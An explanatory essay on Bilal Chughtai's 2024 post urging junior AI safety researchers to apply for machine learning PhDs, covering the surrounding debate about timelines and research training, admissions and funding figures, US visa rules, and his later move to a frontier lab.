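# "You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)": Bilal Chughtai's 2024 post and the advice on AI safety PhDs around it

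## Advice on PhDs in AI safety before November 2024

AI safety is research and other work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. On 29 November 2024 Bilal Chughtai, a researcher in the field, published *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* on the discussion site LessWrong, urging junior safety researchers without firm plans to apply to machine learning PhD programmes that winter. People in the field had already been arguing for some time about whether to do a PhD. A PhD takes years, and many of them expect transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) to arrive soon, perhaps before a new student would graduate.

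### What a PhD involves, and the alternatives

A PhD student in machine learning spends most of their time doing research under an advisor, usually a professor, and finishes by defending a thesis before a panel. Good programmes normally cover fees and pay a modest stipend, and Chughtai tells readers not to start a PhD without funding. In the United States the degree commonly takes five or six years, with classes in the first year or two. British programmes have less coursework and usually take three or four years. Many applications close around 15 December for a start the following September.

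Getting into a PhD programme is hard. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their work, says in its career review *AI safety technical research* that admission to a top-20 machine learning programme requires roughly one workshop paper as first author and one paper as third author at a major conference.

Newcomers to AI safety have alternatives to a PhD. They can work at a nonprofit or a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models), often as engineers who carry out other people's research ideas. They can do independent research, usually funded by short grants. They can also join a brief training programme, such as MATS, which pairs fellows with research mentors, or ARENA, which teaches technical skills. The opportunity cost of a PhD is the value of the best alternative given up, and for some people it is large. *AI safety researcher career review*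 describes a man named Daniel who prepared for an interview for six weeks and got the job, whereas a PhD might have taken him six years.

### Applying before being sure

The advice to apply first and decide later goes back at least to 80,000 Hours' *Why you should consider applying for grad school* (2017). The organisation's advisers had met many people that autumn who seemed more reluctant to apply than the facts warranted. They wrote that someone applying in November would start late the following year, so people should ask whether they might be ready by then. Anyone unsure could apply to keep the option open, since plans change often early in a career. The advisers also gave practical reasons for applying: professors write stronger letters for students they remember, top programmes give more weight to recent research, and a rejection often does no harm to a second attempt.

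The same article warned about what came after the application. It cited figures showing that only 41% of American students in computer and information science had finished their PhDs after ten years, though those numbers are old now and cover the whole discipline. It also put a price on delay. Suppose a year's work loses 8% of its value for every year that it comes later, because the problems are urgent, and suppose a PhD takes eight years and ends at 33, with retirement at 70. By 80,000 Hours' reckoning the graduate would have to be more than twice as productive in each remaining year to make up for the lost time. (The arithmetic gives a figure just under two, if the thesis itself counts for nothing.)

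That calculation doesn't include a forecast about AI. In 2017 few people would have thought to include one, since even those who expected advanced AI early thought it was far enough away to finish a PhD first. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, even "short" timelines for advanced AI meant something like 10 to 20 years.

In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), a guide to the branch of AI safety that tries to make systems do what people intend, Charlie Rogers-Smith reported widespread disagreement about PhDs. He traced most of it to differing views on how well a PhD trains research taste, the skill of telling which ideas are worth pursuing. The second issue was how soon human-level AI would arrive. If it was five years away, a PhD looked bad because the student would probably do no useful work in time, but this concern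 mattered much less if it was fifteen years away.

### Lawsen: fit over forecasts

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (22 March 2023), Alex Lawsen argued that even the second issue deserved less attention than it was getting. Lawsen was then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, but the post gave a personal view. Lawsen mainly objected to people reading a median forecast as a date. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was July 2027. Yet forecasters gave only a 7% chance that it would arrive in 2027 itself. They gave a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years away. They also gave an 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050 and a 9% chance that it already had.

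Lawsen turned these numbers into a rough test. Excluding the 9%, 41 of the remaining 91 points of probability lie beyond a six-year delay. A career that starts six years late therefore keeps about 45% of its value, and the delay is worthwhile if it slightly more than doubles a person's impact. The test is crude because it counts a career that begins a month before AGI at full value, but doesn't count work done after AGI or during the PhD. Lawsen also had little trust in the forecast. Since nobody can predict this well, he thought people should spread their probabilities even more widely, which makes planning around a single year even less sensible.

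Lawsen also objected to counting a PhD as six years of absence. He argued that a PhD resembles an entry-level research job and that some students produce important work during it, such as Collin Burns, who had recently published a notable paper in the second year of a PhD. He added that skipping the degree doesn't always bring the same career forward by six years. If a job requires a PhD, someone who skips the degree ends up on a different path and spends the first years of that path learning too.

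However, the value of a PhD can vary greatly with personal fit. Supervisors differ in how much direction and support they give, and many people should not do a PhD regardless of their AI timelines.

The post makes several exceptions for people who expect AGI very soon. Greater uncertainty about when AGI will arrive makes early dates more likely, as well as late ones. If AGI comes early, it will probably come from scaling up current methods, and academics have less access to the largest models than people in industry. A PhD that only builds skills, with no guarantee of relevant research, is also less appealing if AGI is near. Since many safety careers don't require a PhD, Lawsen called it a mistake to start one without first checking whether you could enter such a career directly.

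Tristan Cook accepted most of these points but replied that they did not establish the claim in the title. He argued that forecast timelines had shortened over the previous few years, so the best number of PhD students in the community had plausibly fallen and the bar for personal fit should rise. Lawsen answered that the value of a PhD depends heavily on fit and only slightly on timelines, and that he distrusted attempts to decide centrally how many people should do what. Cook said he disagreed with the claim about timelines.

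I think most readers would now say that Cook won this exchange, because of what Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours added nine days later.

In his calculation, Lawsen assumed that a year of work before AGI is equally valuable whenever it happens. Todd thought the AI safety community was growing by 40% or more a year, and that one extra person matters more while it is small. He estimated that a year of labour now could be worth three to ten times as much as a year of labour a decade later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. Todd concluded that moving the median estimate of the time to AGI from 25 years to 20 would change little, but that the probability of AGI within ten years could matter a lot.

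Lawsen answered part of this by arguing that a PhD takes up a person's most junior years of work rather than their best ones. Lawsen also argued that researchers working shortly before AGI will know better what it looks like, that a growing field full of newcomers needs more people to direct them, and that it is easier to leave a PhD than to get into one. Todd granted that work might become more valuable as AGI approaches, but neither tried to work out which effects are larger.

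### Gleave: the PhD as training for research leads

A year later, Adam Gleave, who had completed a PhD in AI at Berkeley in 2022, discussed what a PhD teaches, the issue Rogers-Smith had put first. His post, *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (14 March 2024), is about one role, the research lead, who generates research ideas, selects among them and decides how to respond to the results. The term comes from Shah's *FAQ* (2021), a page of career advice that distinguishes research leads from the helpers who carry out their projects. Leads need enough engineering or mathematical ability to run a project, but their skill at developing a research agenda sets them apart. Gleave considered the lack of people with this skill one of the field's main shortages.

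To practise this skill, researchers have to try out ideas and learn which ones work, which is slow because a single test may take six months. An experienced mentor can often tell straight away how promising an idea is. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets feedback about 250 times over five years, along with the reasoning behind it, while someone working alone gets feedback about ten times.

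The weekly lessons are predictions, so they are only as good as the person making them. Gleave accepts this and says that where someone does a PhD matters enormously. He also says students should learn to predict the judgements of other professors, postdocs and senior students, until they have enough points of comparison to disagree with their own advisor.

Independent research offers freedom, but most people who choose it work alone and have no regular mentor. Gleave thought most people needed at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that comments on a document every three months were not enough. Working without a mentor is less of a problem in areas where experiments give quick answers, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI models.

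An engineering job is a faster way than a PhD to learn to build and run experiments, but it gives little practice at choosing what to work on. Managers at industry labs often set the agenda, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR often already have one and employ many junior researchers who may not mentor well. A PhD student has three to five years of funding to try two or more risky agendas, although Gleave admits that many students waste the chance on safe, incremental work.

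The recommendation is narrower than the title suggests. Gleave says that a PhD is not the best preparation for most roles in AI safety, and that an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety. A PhD does little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety, so they have to learn that elsewhere. Becoming a research lead takes around five years, and Gleave concedes that this looks unattractive to anyone who thinks transformative AI is likely within five. If it is ten years away, a graduate would still have about five years to lead research.

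### Objections to Gleave

A LessWrong commenter on Gleave's post thought it had missed the most important objection, that many PhDs teach bad methods. In the commenter's view, students learn to draw inferences poorly and to write in a way that obscures more than it explains, and some face incentives to commit fraud. The commenter wrote that almost any other job would be better preparation for research than a PhD without an honest and capable advisor.

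One respondent agreed that applicants should question an advisor's current students closely before accepting an offer, but rejected the conclusion. They argued that even an ordinary PhD teaches students to compare results with a baseline, repeat runs with different random seeds and report confidence intervals, and that safety researchers without this training often don't. Most people the respondent had seen study under flawed advisors became fine researchers, though the respondent acknowledged that admissions may explain much of this. Admissions may also help explain why most research leads have PhDs, since top programmes pick people who can already do research.

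Someone with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience was less impressed by the training, and guessed that students spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes. If that is typical, Gleave's weekly lessons are rare. Others disputed that mentors are scarce outside universities, pointing to the many researchers who volunteer for programmes like MATS. But those mentorships are temporary, and research taste probably takes years to develop.

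Another commenter said that almost everyone they knew avoided PhDs for personal reasons: the work is depressing and badly paid, advisors have little incentive to teach, and PhD students themselves often warn others off. The reply was that enjoyment depends heavily on the person and the advisor, so people should try a short stint of academic research first. It also said that much of the misery comes from learning to lead research, where feedback is slow, and that people would face this outside a PhD too. This is a fair defence of PhDs compared with independent research, where Gleave suspects mental health may be just as bad, but a weaker one compared with structured engineering jobs, where he thinks mental health is often better.

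In the discussion of Lawsen's post, a researcher using the name jacquesthibs said he had avoided a PhD partly because of pay. He still thought the decision was worthwhile, but had found it harder to learn rigour, publish papers and gain credibility without a PhD.

In a comment on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism community, Ryan Carey raised a problem that better training cannot solve. He was already a research lead but found the available careers unappealing because large funders backed a narrow range of topics, small ones took months to decide and paid for a year at a time, and academic jobs paid much less than engineering. Gleave agreed that exploratory work could get very little support unless funders could quickly see its promise.

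Gleave had compared timelines of five and ten years to transformative AI. A commenter objected that expecting it *within* ten years is different from expecting it *in about* ten years, because if it could come in one year or in nine, a person should start research as soon as possible. The reply was that research need not be useful in every possible future. A PhD that makes someone's research three times as good may be worthwhile even if it leaves them half as much time to do that research.

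Whether three times is enough depends on how the probability of transformative AI is spread over time. Suppose that research is worth the same in any year before transformative AI and that five years of PhD produce nothing. If AI arrives in exactly ten years, the graduate has five working years instead of ten and must be twice as good to achieve as much. If it is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years, the expected working time falls from 5 years to 1.25, and the graduate must be four times as good. But if the chance of arrival each year, given that AI has not yet arrived, is constant, with even odds of arrival by year ten, expected working time falls only from about 14.4 years to 10.2 because AI may arrive much later. The graduate then needs to be only 1.4 times as good. A PhD that includes useful safety research lowers the required improvement in all three cases, and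 the person who offered the threefold estimate thought that people motivated by catastrophic risk should generally do only that kind of PhD.

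## The argument of the post: apply now, decide later

In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, Chughtai asks readers to apply before the December deadlines and decide later whether to enrol. Applying is a smaller commitment than enrolling, so readers don't yet have to estimate how much better a PhD would make them, and Chughtai can leave most of the dispute over timelines open.

### What Chughtai claims

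Chughtai is writing for junior AI safety researchers who might want to stay in the field but have no definite plans for the next year, particularly those who have just finished MATS, ARENA or something similar. Many of those he talked to were in this position. Some went into independent research, while others applied for competitive safety jobs. He tells them that the possible gain from applying to machine learning PhDs, weighted by its probability, might justify the time it takes.

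Chughtai thinks applying might make sense even for someone who isn't sure that they want a PhD, that research is the best way for them to contribute, or that they want to work on AI safety at all. They only need to think each of these is likely enough and have no better plan. He doesn't specify how likely each has to be.

Chughtai explicitly does not argue that readers should do a PhD, so a reader could agree with the whole post, apply, and still decline every offer. He takes no strong position on whether someone with a competitive alternative should turn it down, and refers readers to Gleave and others for the fuller case.

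### Reasons to want an offer

An offer is only useful if a PhD might turn out to be the best choice, so Chughtai briefly argues for doing one. A PhD is the usual way to train as a researcher, and students get to test their own ideas, which builds research taste. He repeats Gleave's point that AI safety lacks research leads, though he notes that most people with PhDs don't become research leads.

A PhD offers about as much freedom as independent research, along with an advisor, computing power, colleagues and some structure. It is also steadier. Chughtai says grants for individuals had become much harder to get and nobody could predict the supply far ahead. A PhD gives far more freedom than a job to choose what to work on, and he suggests it might suit people who constantly feel that every researcher they talk to is misguided.

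Some employers also want the credential, especially large organisations that can't easily judge technical skill. Chughtai gives the example of government agencies, which tend to care more about degrees than small start-ups do. Anyone who hopes to run a safety lab as a professor needs a PhD. Chughtai's last reason is that a student who finds something better can leave the programme.

These benefits arrive at different times. Students have funding and freedom from the start and develop research taste gradually, but they get the credential and the chance of a professorship only if they finish the degree. Someone who expects to leave early if AI advances quickly can't count on getting all of these benefits in full.

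A PhD looks less steady now than it did when Chughtai wrote. In March 2025, while people who had taken his advice were waiting for answers, several American universities reportedly cut back or withdrew graduate offers because they expected to lose federal research money. Fortune (2025) named the University of Pennsylvania, West Virginia University and the University of California at San Diego. A professor at Pennsylvania said departments had instructions to "unaccept" informal offers.

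Some existing students also had to abandon their thesis work, find new advisors or graduate more than a year late after federal agencies ended grants, according to Miller and Smith in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*. Miller and Smith work for the Association of American Universities, which has an interest in more research funding, and they don't estimate how many students this happened to. They also say universities used their own money to support current students through the gaps.

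American science, engineering and health programmes had a record 315,100 doctoral students in 2025, 1% more than the year before, even though fewer people started (Quinn, 2026, *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*). So the cuts seem to have hurt applicants more than students, and a funded PhD is probably still steadier than a series of short grants.

### The cost of waiting a year

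Chughtai's main argument for applying immediately is based on the academic calendar. Someone who applied in December 2024 could start in September 2025, but waiting for the next round would delay the start until at least September 2026. In the nine months between applying and starting, the applicant might get a good job, discover that they dislike research, or change their mind about where AI is heading. Applying therefore has option value, because the applicant can decide whether to do the PhD later, when they know more.

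Chughtai says applicants can wait until September to decide, although he recommends being open with the advisor about it. This is true in a sense, but at American universities the normal time to decide is April. Many of them have signed the *April 15 Resolution* (2026), which the Council of Graduate Schools (CGS) maintains. It lets students wait until 15 April to answer an offer of funding, but once they accept, both sides are expected to honour the agreement. A student who changes their mind after 15 April must withdraw in writing.

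CGS's *April 15 Resolution FAQ* says the student doesn't need the university's permission to withdraw. It also warns that some programmes don't take part, and that participating programmes may ask applicants for a progress report before April and cancel the funding of those who don't reply.

An applicant can therefore keep the option open for about four months without inconveniencing anyone much, because departments expect people to decline in April. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of North American computing departments, 141 departments reported 5,955 doctoral offers and 3,140 new students, so nearly half the offers went unused. Keeping the option open until September, however, means accepting a place while privately doubting that you'll take it, and a department that loses a student in August may not be able to give the place to anyone else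 that year.

How much an applicant loses by waiting a year depends on what they would do with it. Gleave thinks a year or two as an engineer can be a good start for a future research lead, who can then begin the PhD with more independence. Someone with a job like that loses much less than a year by waiting, but an applicant who would spend the year alone, without a mentor, looking for the next grant, would lose more.

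Gleave also gives a reason to apply that I think is better than the application deadlines. He recommends pursuing several paths at once, because the best option on one path is usually much better than the typical option on another. Until offers arrive, applicants can only compare jobs with an average PhD, but the PhD they are offered may come with an excellent advisor or a poor one.

### A worked example

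The numbers in this example are invented. Let C be the cost of applying, p the chance of a good offer, and q the chance that a PhD is the best choice once the offer has arrived. Let V be how much better the PhD then is than the next best alternative. If C and V are both in weeks of work, applying is worthwhile when

p × q × V > C.

Suppose applying takes two weeks, the chance of a good offer is 30%, and the chance that a PhD is then the best choice is 40%. The applicant would start a PhD 12% of the time, so for applying to break even, the PhD has to be worth about 17 weeks more than the alternative in those cases. That is around 6% of a five-year programme, which is a small advantage to require for someone whose main alternative is independent research on short grants.

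Suppose the chances are 5% and 20%. The applicant then has only a 1% chance of using the option, so it has to be worth 200 weeks of work, or nearly four years, to justify applying. A person with a forty-year career ahead might conceivably gain that much. But if transformative AI is ten years away and the PhD takes five of them, the graduate would have to get almost 80% more done in the remaining five years than they otherwise would, so the argument fails for most people with those odds.

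Two weeks is a reasonable guess at how long applying takes. Chughtai guesses that even a basic effort takes several full days, and that careful applications to many places could take weeks. If applying takes only three working days, the option has to be worth 5 weeks in the favourable case and 60 in the unfavourable one. However, a hurried application is probably less likely to succeed, which cancels some of the saving.

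Chughtai puts application fees at around $80 per programme, or $560 for seven. They can be much higher. In *Reflections of a Pinoy applying to CS PhD programs abroad*, ljvmiranda921 (2025) reports paying between $1,350 and $1,500 for seven programmes after missing some fee-waiver deadlines. If the applicant values a week of work at $1,500, fees at the top of that range are equivalent to another week of work. The option then has to be worth 25 weeks instead of 17 in the favourable case, and 300 instead of 200 in the other. This doesn't change the conclusion in either case, though $1,500 is a lot of money for someone without a job.

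Applying also has some value even if nothing comes of it. Chughtai had applied the year before, after a safety research programme and about a year of technical work, while quite unsure that he wanted a PhD. He probably spent too long on the applications, but they forced him to work out his interests, and he had good conversations with professors. He received a few good offers and became keener on a PhD over the following year, although he still said he might not do one. He was confident that applying had been the right decision. His experience shows how applying is supposed to keep the option of a PhD open, but he was an applicant who received offers.

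### Estimating the chances

Most of the argument depends on p and q, and Chughtai gives no numbers for either. We can roughly check p for the round he was writing about using the survey. CRA counted 47,267 applications to computing PhDs at 125 departments, compared with the 5,955 offers from 141 departments. That is about one offer for every eight applications, though the two sets of departments don't quite match.

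An applicant's overall chance is better than one in eight, because most people apply to several places. Seven independent applications, each with a one in eight chance, would give a 61% chance of at least one offer. But applications aren't independent, since every department sees much the same record and letters. The one in eight average also includes many departments that a safety researcher might not want to attend. An estimate of 30% may be too low for someone with the publications that 80,000 Hours describes as the usual standard for a top programme, and even 5% could be too high for someone with no papers and no established researcher to vouch for them.

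The number of places has also been shrinking. In the 63 departments that CRA tracks over time, 15% fewer students started computer science PhDs in 2025 than in 2024. Miller and Smith report that 55 major American universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral applicants across all subjects for autumn 2026, and that some universities paused admissions altogether, turning away strong candidates in fields including AI. Applications from abroad fell by 21%, which may reduce the competition, but foreign applicants also risk being unable to take up an offer because the Trump administration has restricted student visas. Quinn reports that 16.2% fewer students on temporary visas began full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health in 2025.

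To estimate q, an applicant can start with the three doubts Chughtai allows: whether they want a PhD, whether research is their best contribution, and whether they want to work on AI safety. If they are 75% sure of each and treat them as independent, they should be 42% sure of all three. At 60% each, that falls to 22%. These figures are probably too low, since people who want a PhD also tend to think research suits them. But even if all three hold, the PhD may not be the best option available by then.

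It's also risky to estimate p and q separately. A strong research record makes both a good PhD offer and a good job offer more likely, so the people with the best chance of getting into a PhD may need one least. If q is 40% for applicants in general but 20% for those who receive good offers, the option gets used only 6% of the time and has to be worth 33 weeks. But q could also be higher for people with good offers, because a good offer often comes with a good advisor, which is a reason to accept it. The sensible method is to imagine having the PhD offer, along with the jobs that the same record would bring, and then estimate how likely you would be to choose the PhD.

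The same problem limits the use of a PhD as a backup. Chughtai says people need a backup because the safety job market is so competitive. But a thin research record that keeps someone from getting a safety job will often keep them from getting a good PhD offer too. He also admits that a PhD isn't quite a backup plan, and calls it a good place to develop a plan.

### Leaving early

Chughtai says very little about timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work. He mentions them mainly when he claims that a PhD does not lock anyone in for six years. Students who think timelines might be short can leave if they find somewhere they could have more influence. He seems to have made this point more prominent after publication, since a podcast listing for *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* has what looks like an earlier summary, without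 the sentence about leaving.

The ability to leave limits the loss from a bad decision, but it doesn't show that starting was a good one. People can leave jobs too, and an engineer can usually resign with less awkwardness than a student. The relevant comparison is between the first year or two of a PhD and the same time spent on something else. In the United States, students spend some of that time on classes. Gleave also advises new students to first get better at carrying out research, if necessary on other people's ideas and on projects unrelated to safety. A student who follows that advice and leaves after two years may have had little of the training that made a PhD attractive.

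Chughtai warns that leaving might also upset the advisor and have bad effects on the safety community. A professor who has lost two students to AI companies might reasonably hesitate before taking a third applicant with the same interests. Chughtai thinks the problem is less with people interested in safety than with highly agentic people, who readily act on their own initiative, though he adds that the two groups overlap. This distinction doesn't help much, because an advisor who notices the overlap will be wary of safety applicants whatever the cause. Little of this harm falls on the person leaving, so they will consider it only if they make a point of doing so.

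A student can sometimes fix the problem without leaving. Chughtai points out that someone at a disappointing university can often visit another lab or work from a city with many safety researchers, such as Berkeley, Boston or London. This is a good option for someone in a dull department, but it doesn't help someone who has concluded that the work needs to happen inside a frontier lab.

### Who might not apply

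Chughtai's exceptions are mostly cases where p, q or V is low. People who have tried technical research, perhaps through a short programme, and decided that it isn't for them should consider something else. Strong engineers may do more good by carrying out other people's projects. He still weakly recommends that they apply, because applying takes little effort and jobs are scarce, but an engineer who already has a good job offer has little reason to spend two weeks on applications.

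People without clear evidence of research ability, or without strong letters from established researchers who have supervised them, may struggle to get into a good programme. Chughtai doesn't tell them not to apply. But for many of them the invented 5% is closer to the truth than the 30%, and they might do better to spend the two weeks finishing a paper that would improve their chances the following year.

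Finally, the quality of the programme matters. Chughtai says a weaker one may provide little beyond freedom and funding, but guesses that even this is better than independent research for most people. Gleave was comparing low-ranked programmes with engineering jobs at top safety nonprofits when he warned about them, so both could be right. A mediocre offer may be worth accepting for someone who would otherwise work alone, but not for someone with a job offer from a strong team.

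## Replies to the post, and what its author did next

Hardly anyone who replied to Chughtai disputed his argument. By June 2026 the post had 115 points and 19 comments on LessWrong, according to his author page there. Most of the comments were about whether and how readers could still act on the advice that winter. One person agreed that readers should apply to PhD programmes, but recommended stem cell biology. The lack of dissent is weak evidence for the argument, since people who had already ruled out a PhD had little reason to comment on a post about applying for one.

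### Two weeks to the deadline

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* came out 16 days before the common 15 December deadline, and some programmes closed within a week. It ends with instructions for people who have never applied. Chughtai tells them to read a proper guide first, because admissions follow arbitrary conventions and breaking them makes an applicant look like an outsider. He also tells them to ask three people for letters of recommendation immediately and have others in reserve, because it is already late to ask.

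After choosing programmes, applicants should fill in each form as far as the page that requests references, to give referees as much time as possible. Emailing professors is optional, but the emails shouldn't be generic. The statement of purpose covers the applicant's interests, their best work so far and the people they might want to work with. Chughtai suggests asking a language model to point out obvious flaws before the applicant pays and submits.

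A software engineer at a large technology company in the San Francisco Bay Area replied that the post had made them seriously consider applying. They had vaguely assumed that PhDs took too long and offered too little computing power compared with industry. They changed their mind because of the long wait before starting and the reminder that students can take better opportunities when they come up. But they thought it was almost impossible to produce a good application in two weeks. ChatGPT's estimate for applying to a single programme was 43 to 59 hours of work, and Claude's was 37 to 55, both spread over four to six weeks.

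One commenter, who had once applied to machine learning PhDs in two weeks and received an offer, called these estimates "wildly high". Another had started 12 days earlier, wasn't working on it full time, and expected to have fairly polished applications ready for a 1 December deadline. A third accepted that two weeks was possible but agreed with the engineer that the post would have been more useful earlier in the year.

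The hours the chatbots estimated come to about five to seven and a half working days, which is within Chughtai's own range of a few days to a few weeks. The disagreement was over the four to six weeks, which depend on other people, since an applicant who can write a statement in a weekend may still have to wait for professors' letters.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had given feedback on the post, also thought two weeks was enough, especially for someone who could take time off work. He said the hard part was the recommendation letters, particularly for applicants who had done little research with other people. He told the engineer not to feel awkward about asking at short notice, since several people had asked him for letters that way that week. He suggested giving each referee notes on what the applicant had done while working with them and what it showed about the applicant.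 He thought it was even better to offer each referee a rough draft to edit, as long as the drafts weren't too alike. The engineer decided to apply, and two of the three people they emailed soon agreed to write letters.

Nanda's advice makes a letter quicker to write, but it doesn't help if the referee has little to say about the applicant. An applicant can probably apply in two weeks if three researchers already know their work well. Otherwise, they need a research project more than an extra month, and the most useful comment in the thread for them may be the engineer's question about what to do now in order to apply next December.

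Other applicants take far longer. In *My Ph.D. Application Experience*, an account of the round that closed in late 2025, officialadithya describes spending months on the list of universities alone and settling it only in mid-November. Each university had to have at least two possible advisors. The list had 15 definite choices and six possible ones, and officialadithya eventually applied to 19. At Chughtai's typical fee of $80, 19 applications would cost $1,520.

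### How many applications, and where

A commenter who agreed with the post recommended sending lots of applications, because admissions are noisy and most of the work goes into the first application. The letters and the basic statement can then be reused with small changes. Another commenter disagreed, though their experience was in chemistry. They had tailored each application to the university, which had worked well, and they knew better-qualified people who spent less time on each application and were rejected from a much higher proportion of places.

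Another reply said the answer depends on the field. In ecology and evolution, a student usually joins a particular professor's group from the start, so fit with that professor matters a lot. The commenter was less sure about computer science, but said many programmes there let students choose an advisor after admission.

An applicant can take only one place, so the thing to measure is the chance of at least one offer, not the share of applications that fail. Suppose someone has time for either ten quick applications or four tailored ones, and each quick one has a 12.5% chance. If the results are independent, the ten give a 74% chance of at least one offer. Each tailored application would need a 28% chance to match that. But the same letters go to every department, so the results aren't fully independent, and sending more applications helps less than these figures suggest. A sensible compromise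 is to reuse most of the statement and rewrite the part about possible advisors for each programme.

Once the engineer had decided to apply, they posted a list of 12 universities, with Berkeley first, and asked what they had missed. The reply said that Berkeley had historically had the most people thinking about existential risks from AI. It also recommended Toronto, which was on the list, and Harvard and Northeastern, which weren't, partly because Boston has strong student groups. But its main advice was to look for advisors who shared the engineer's interests before thinking about universities. Those interests were mainly scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Another commenter pointed to Arkose's database of professors, which can be filtered for PhD openings, and Chughtai added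 it to the post.

The engineer had also asked whether any of these universities was clearly worse than staying in their current job. The reply didn't answer this, although it was the more important question. A well-paid engineer gives up much more by starting a PhD than someone with no firm plans does.

For people interested in studying in Britain, Stephen McAleese recommended the centres for doctoral training, which admit funded students in yearly groups. He listed two at Oxford and one each at Edinburgh, Bristol and King's College London, and put their acceptance rate at about 10%. If that is right, they are slightly harder to get into than the average North American computing department, which makes about one offer for every eight applications.

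His list didn't include the SAINTS centre at the University of York, which took its first students in September 2024. According to SAINTS CDT (2024), it is the first multidisciplinary British PhD programme that deals only with AI safety. Another commenter thought these centres give more weight to grades, whereas admission to a PhD funded from a professor's grant depends almost entirely on that professor's opinion. Some British programmes have spring deadlines for students who bring their own funding, which could help someone who misses the December deadlines and wins a scholarship elsewhere.

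### Working in the United States afterwards

In a comment, Henry Sleight gave a reason for applying that isn't in the post. He wrote that studying in the United States is one of the easiest ways to get long-term permission to work there, especially for people who are junior or have an unusual work history. If someone else funds the PhD, it is also far cheaper than almost every alternative.

Foreign students on the usual F-1 visa can work in their field through Optional Practical Training (OPT). Each level of education gives them up to 12 months, and a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics adds another 24, according to *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026), a copy of a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announcement. Someone who finishes a machine learning PhD can therefore work for up to three years before needing other permission to stay.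 Five years of study and three of work make eight years in the country, which may be long enough for someone who expects transformative AI within ten years.

The route has become less secure since Sleight wrote. Previously, foreign students could stay for as long as their programme took, provided they followed the rules. In July 2026 DHS published a final rule that replaces this with a fixed period of at most four years at a time, as CUPA-HR (2026), an association for university personnel staff, explains. The rule was due to take effect on 15 September 2026.

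Students who need longer must ask the immigration service for an extension, or leave the country and request readmission at the border, according to the University of Washington's *DHS publishes final rule replacing duration of status*. An American PhD usually takes longer than four years, so most foreign doctoral students will have to do one of these before they graduate.

A second change is only a proposal so far. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), published in October, would charge colleges $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. DHS says the fees would reduce fraud and protect American workers. Alonso (2026) reported in November, in *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions*, that dozens of colleges had objected in public comments that they couldn't afford the fees. They also argued that passing the fees on to students would create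 a "pay-to-play" system. If the final rule let employers cover the fees, a frontier lab could easily pay $100,000 for a researcher it wanted, but a small safety nonprofit might not be able to.

Sleight's point still holds under the current rules, but someone who applies this December and starts in September 2027 would probably graduate in 2032 or later, and the rules could change several times before then. An applicant therefore shouldn't give the point much weight when choosing between a PhD and a good job in another country.

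Chughtai's point that students can leave a PhD is also weaker for foreign students in the United States, because an F-1 visa is only for people pursuing a full course of study. Those who drop out to join a safety team there need another legal basis for working. Foreign applicants would do well to check their options before counting on being able to leave.

### Chughtai takes a job

Chughtai's own PhD offers came from applications he made in 2023, which normally lead to a start in September 2024. In November 2024 he still hadn't started, and said he was "quite excited about the prospect". He had presumably deferred, which would have given him about a year longer to decide than the nine months he describes to readers. Other applicants could do the same if their department allows it.

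On 5 January 2025, 37 days after urging others to apply, Chughtai announced he was about to join the safety team of a frontier lab. He didn't name the lab, but he now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. He seems to have had other options before that too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey published that month, lists his affiliation as Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. He was probably choosing between a PhD and good jobs, whereas many of his readers were choosing between a PhD and independent research.

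The announcement was part of a longer post, *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which collects the arguments he had considered before accepting. One reason it gives for joining a lab is that safety researchers there can use unreleased models and large amounts of computing power, which matters for work such as testing whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. A commenter thought this advantage was easy to exaggerate, because lab infrastructure makes bigger experiments possible but small ones slightly more annoying to run.

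Labs also offer a shorter route to impact. Safety research only helps if it influences the AI systems that end up mattering, and an outsider has to hope that people at the lab read the work, find it convincing and change what they do. Inside the lab, making that case is part of a manager's job, although Chughtai warns that this doesn't always work. If AGI is near, outside research has less time to reach the labs at all. The November post had mentioned short timelines mainly as a reason a student might leave a PhD, but here they are a reason to be at a lab already.

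The January post is also quite favourable to PhDs. Chughtai expects most lab researchers to have their impact by speeding up an existing agenda, unless they are very senior. He says that most promising safety agendas began outside the labs, such as AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered and which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. He thinks a PhD, by contrast, offers a lot of freedom and is a "uniquely good place" to develop research taste, though it has other downsides. His counterarguments are that a new idea may come too late if timelines are short, and that personal incentives favour the labs.

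Chughtai notes that labs pay technical staff extremely well and that the jobs are very prestigious. One commenter thought that money and status were the main reasons people work at labs, and that the post should have been clearer about this. Chughtai replied that he had discussed both under career capital, but perhaps should have separated them out.

He deliberately doesn't compare a lab job with any particular alternative, and he doesn't mention his PhD offers. The post shows which arguments he took seriously, but not which of them led to his decision. He also says that far more people want to join lab safety teams than the teams can hire, so most readers of the November post couldn't have made the same choice.

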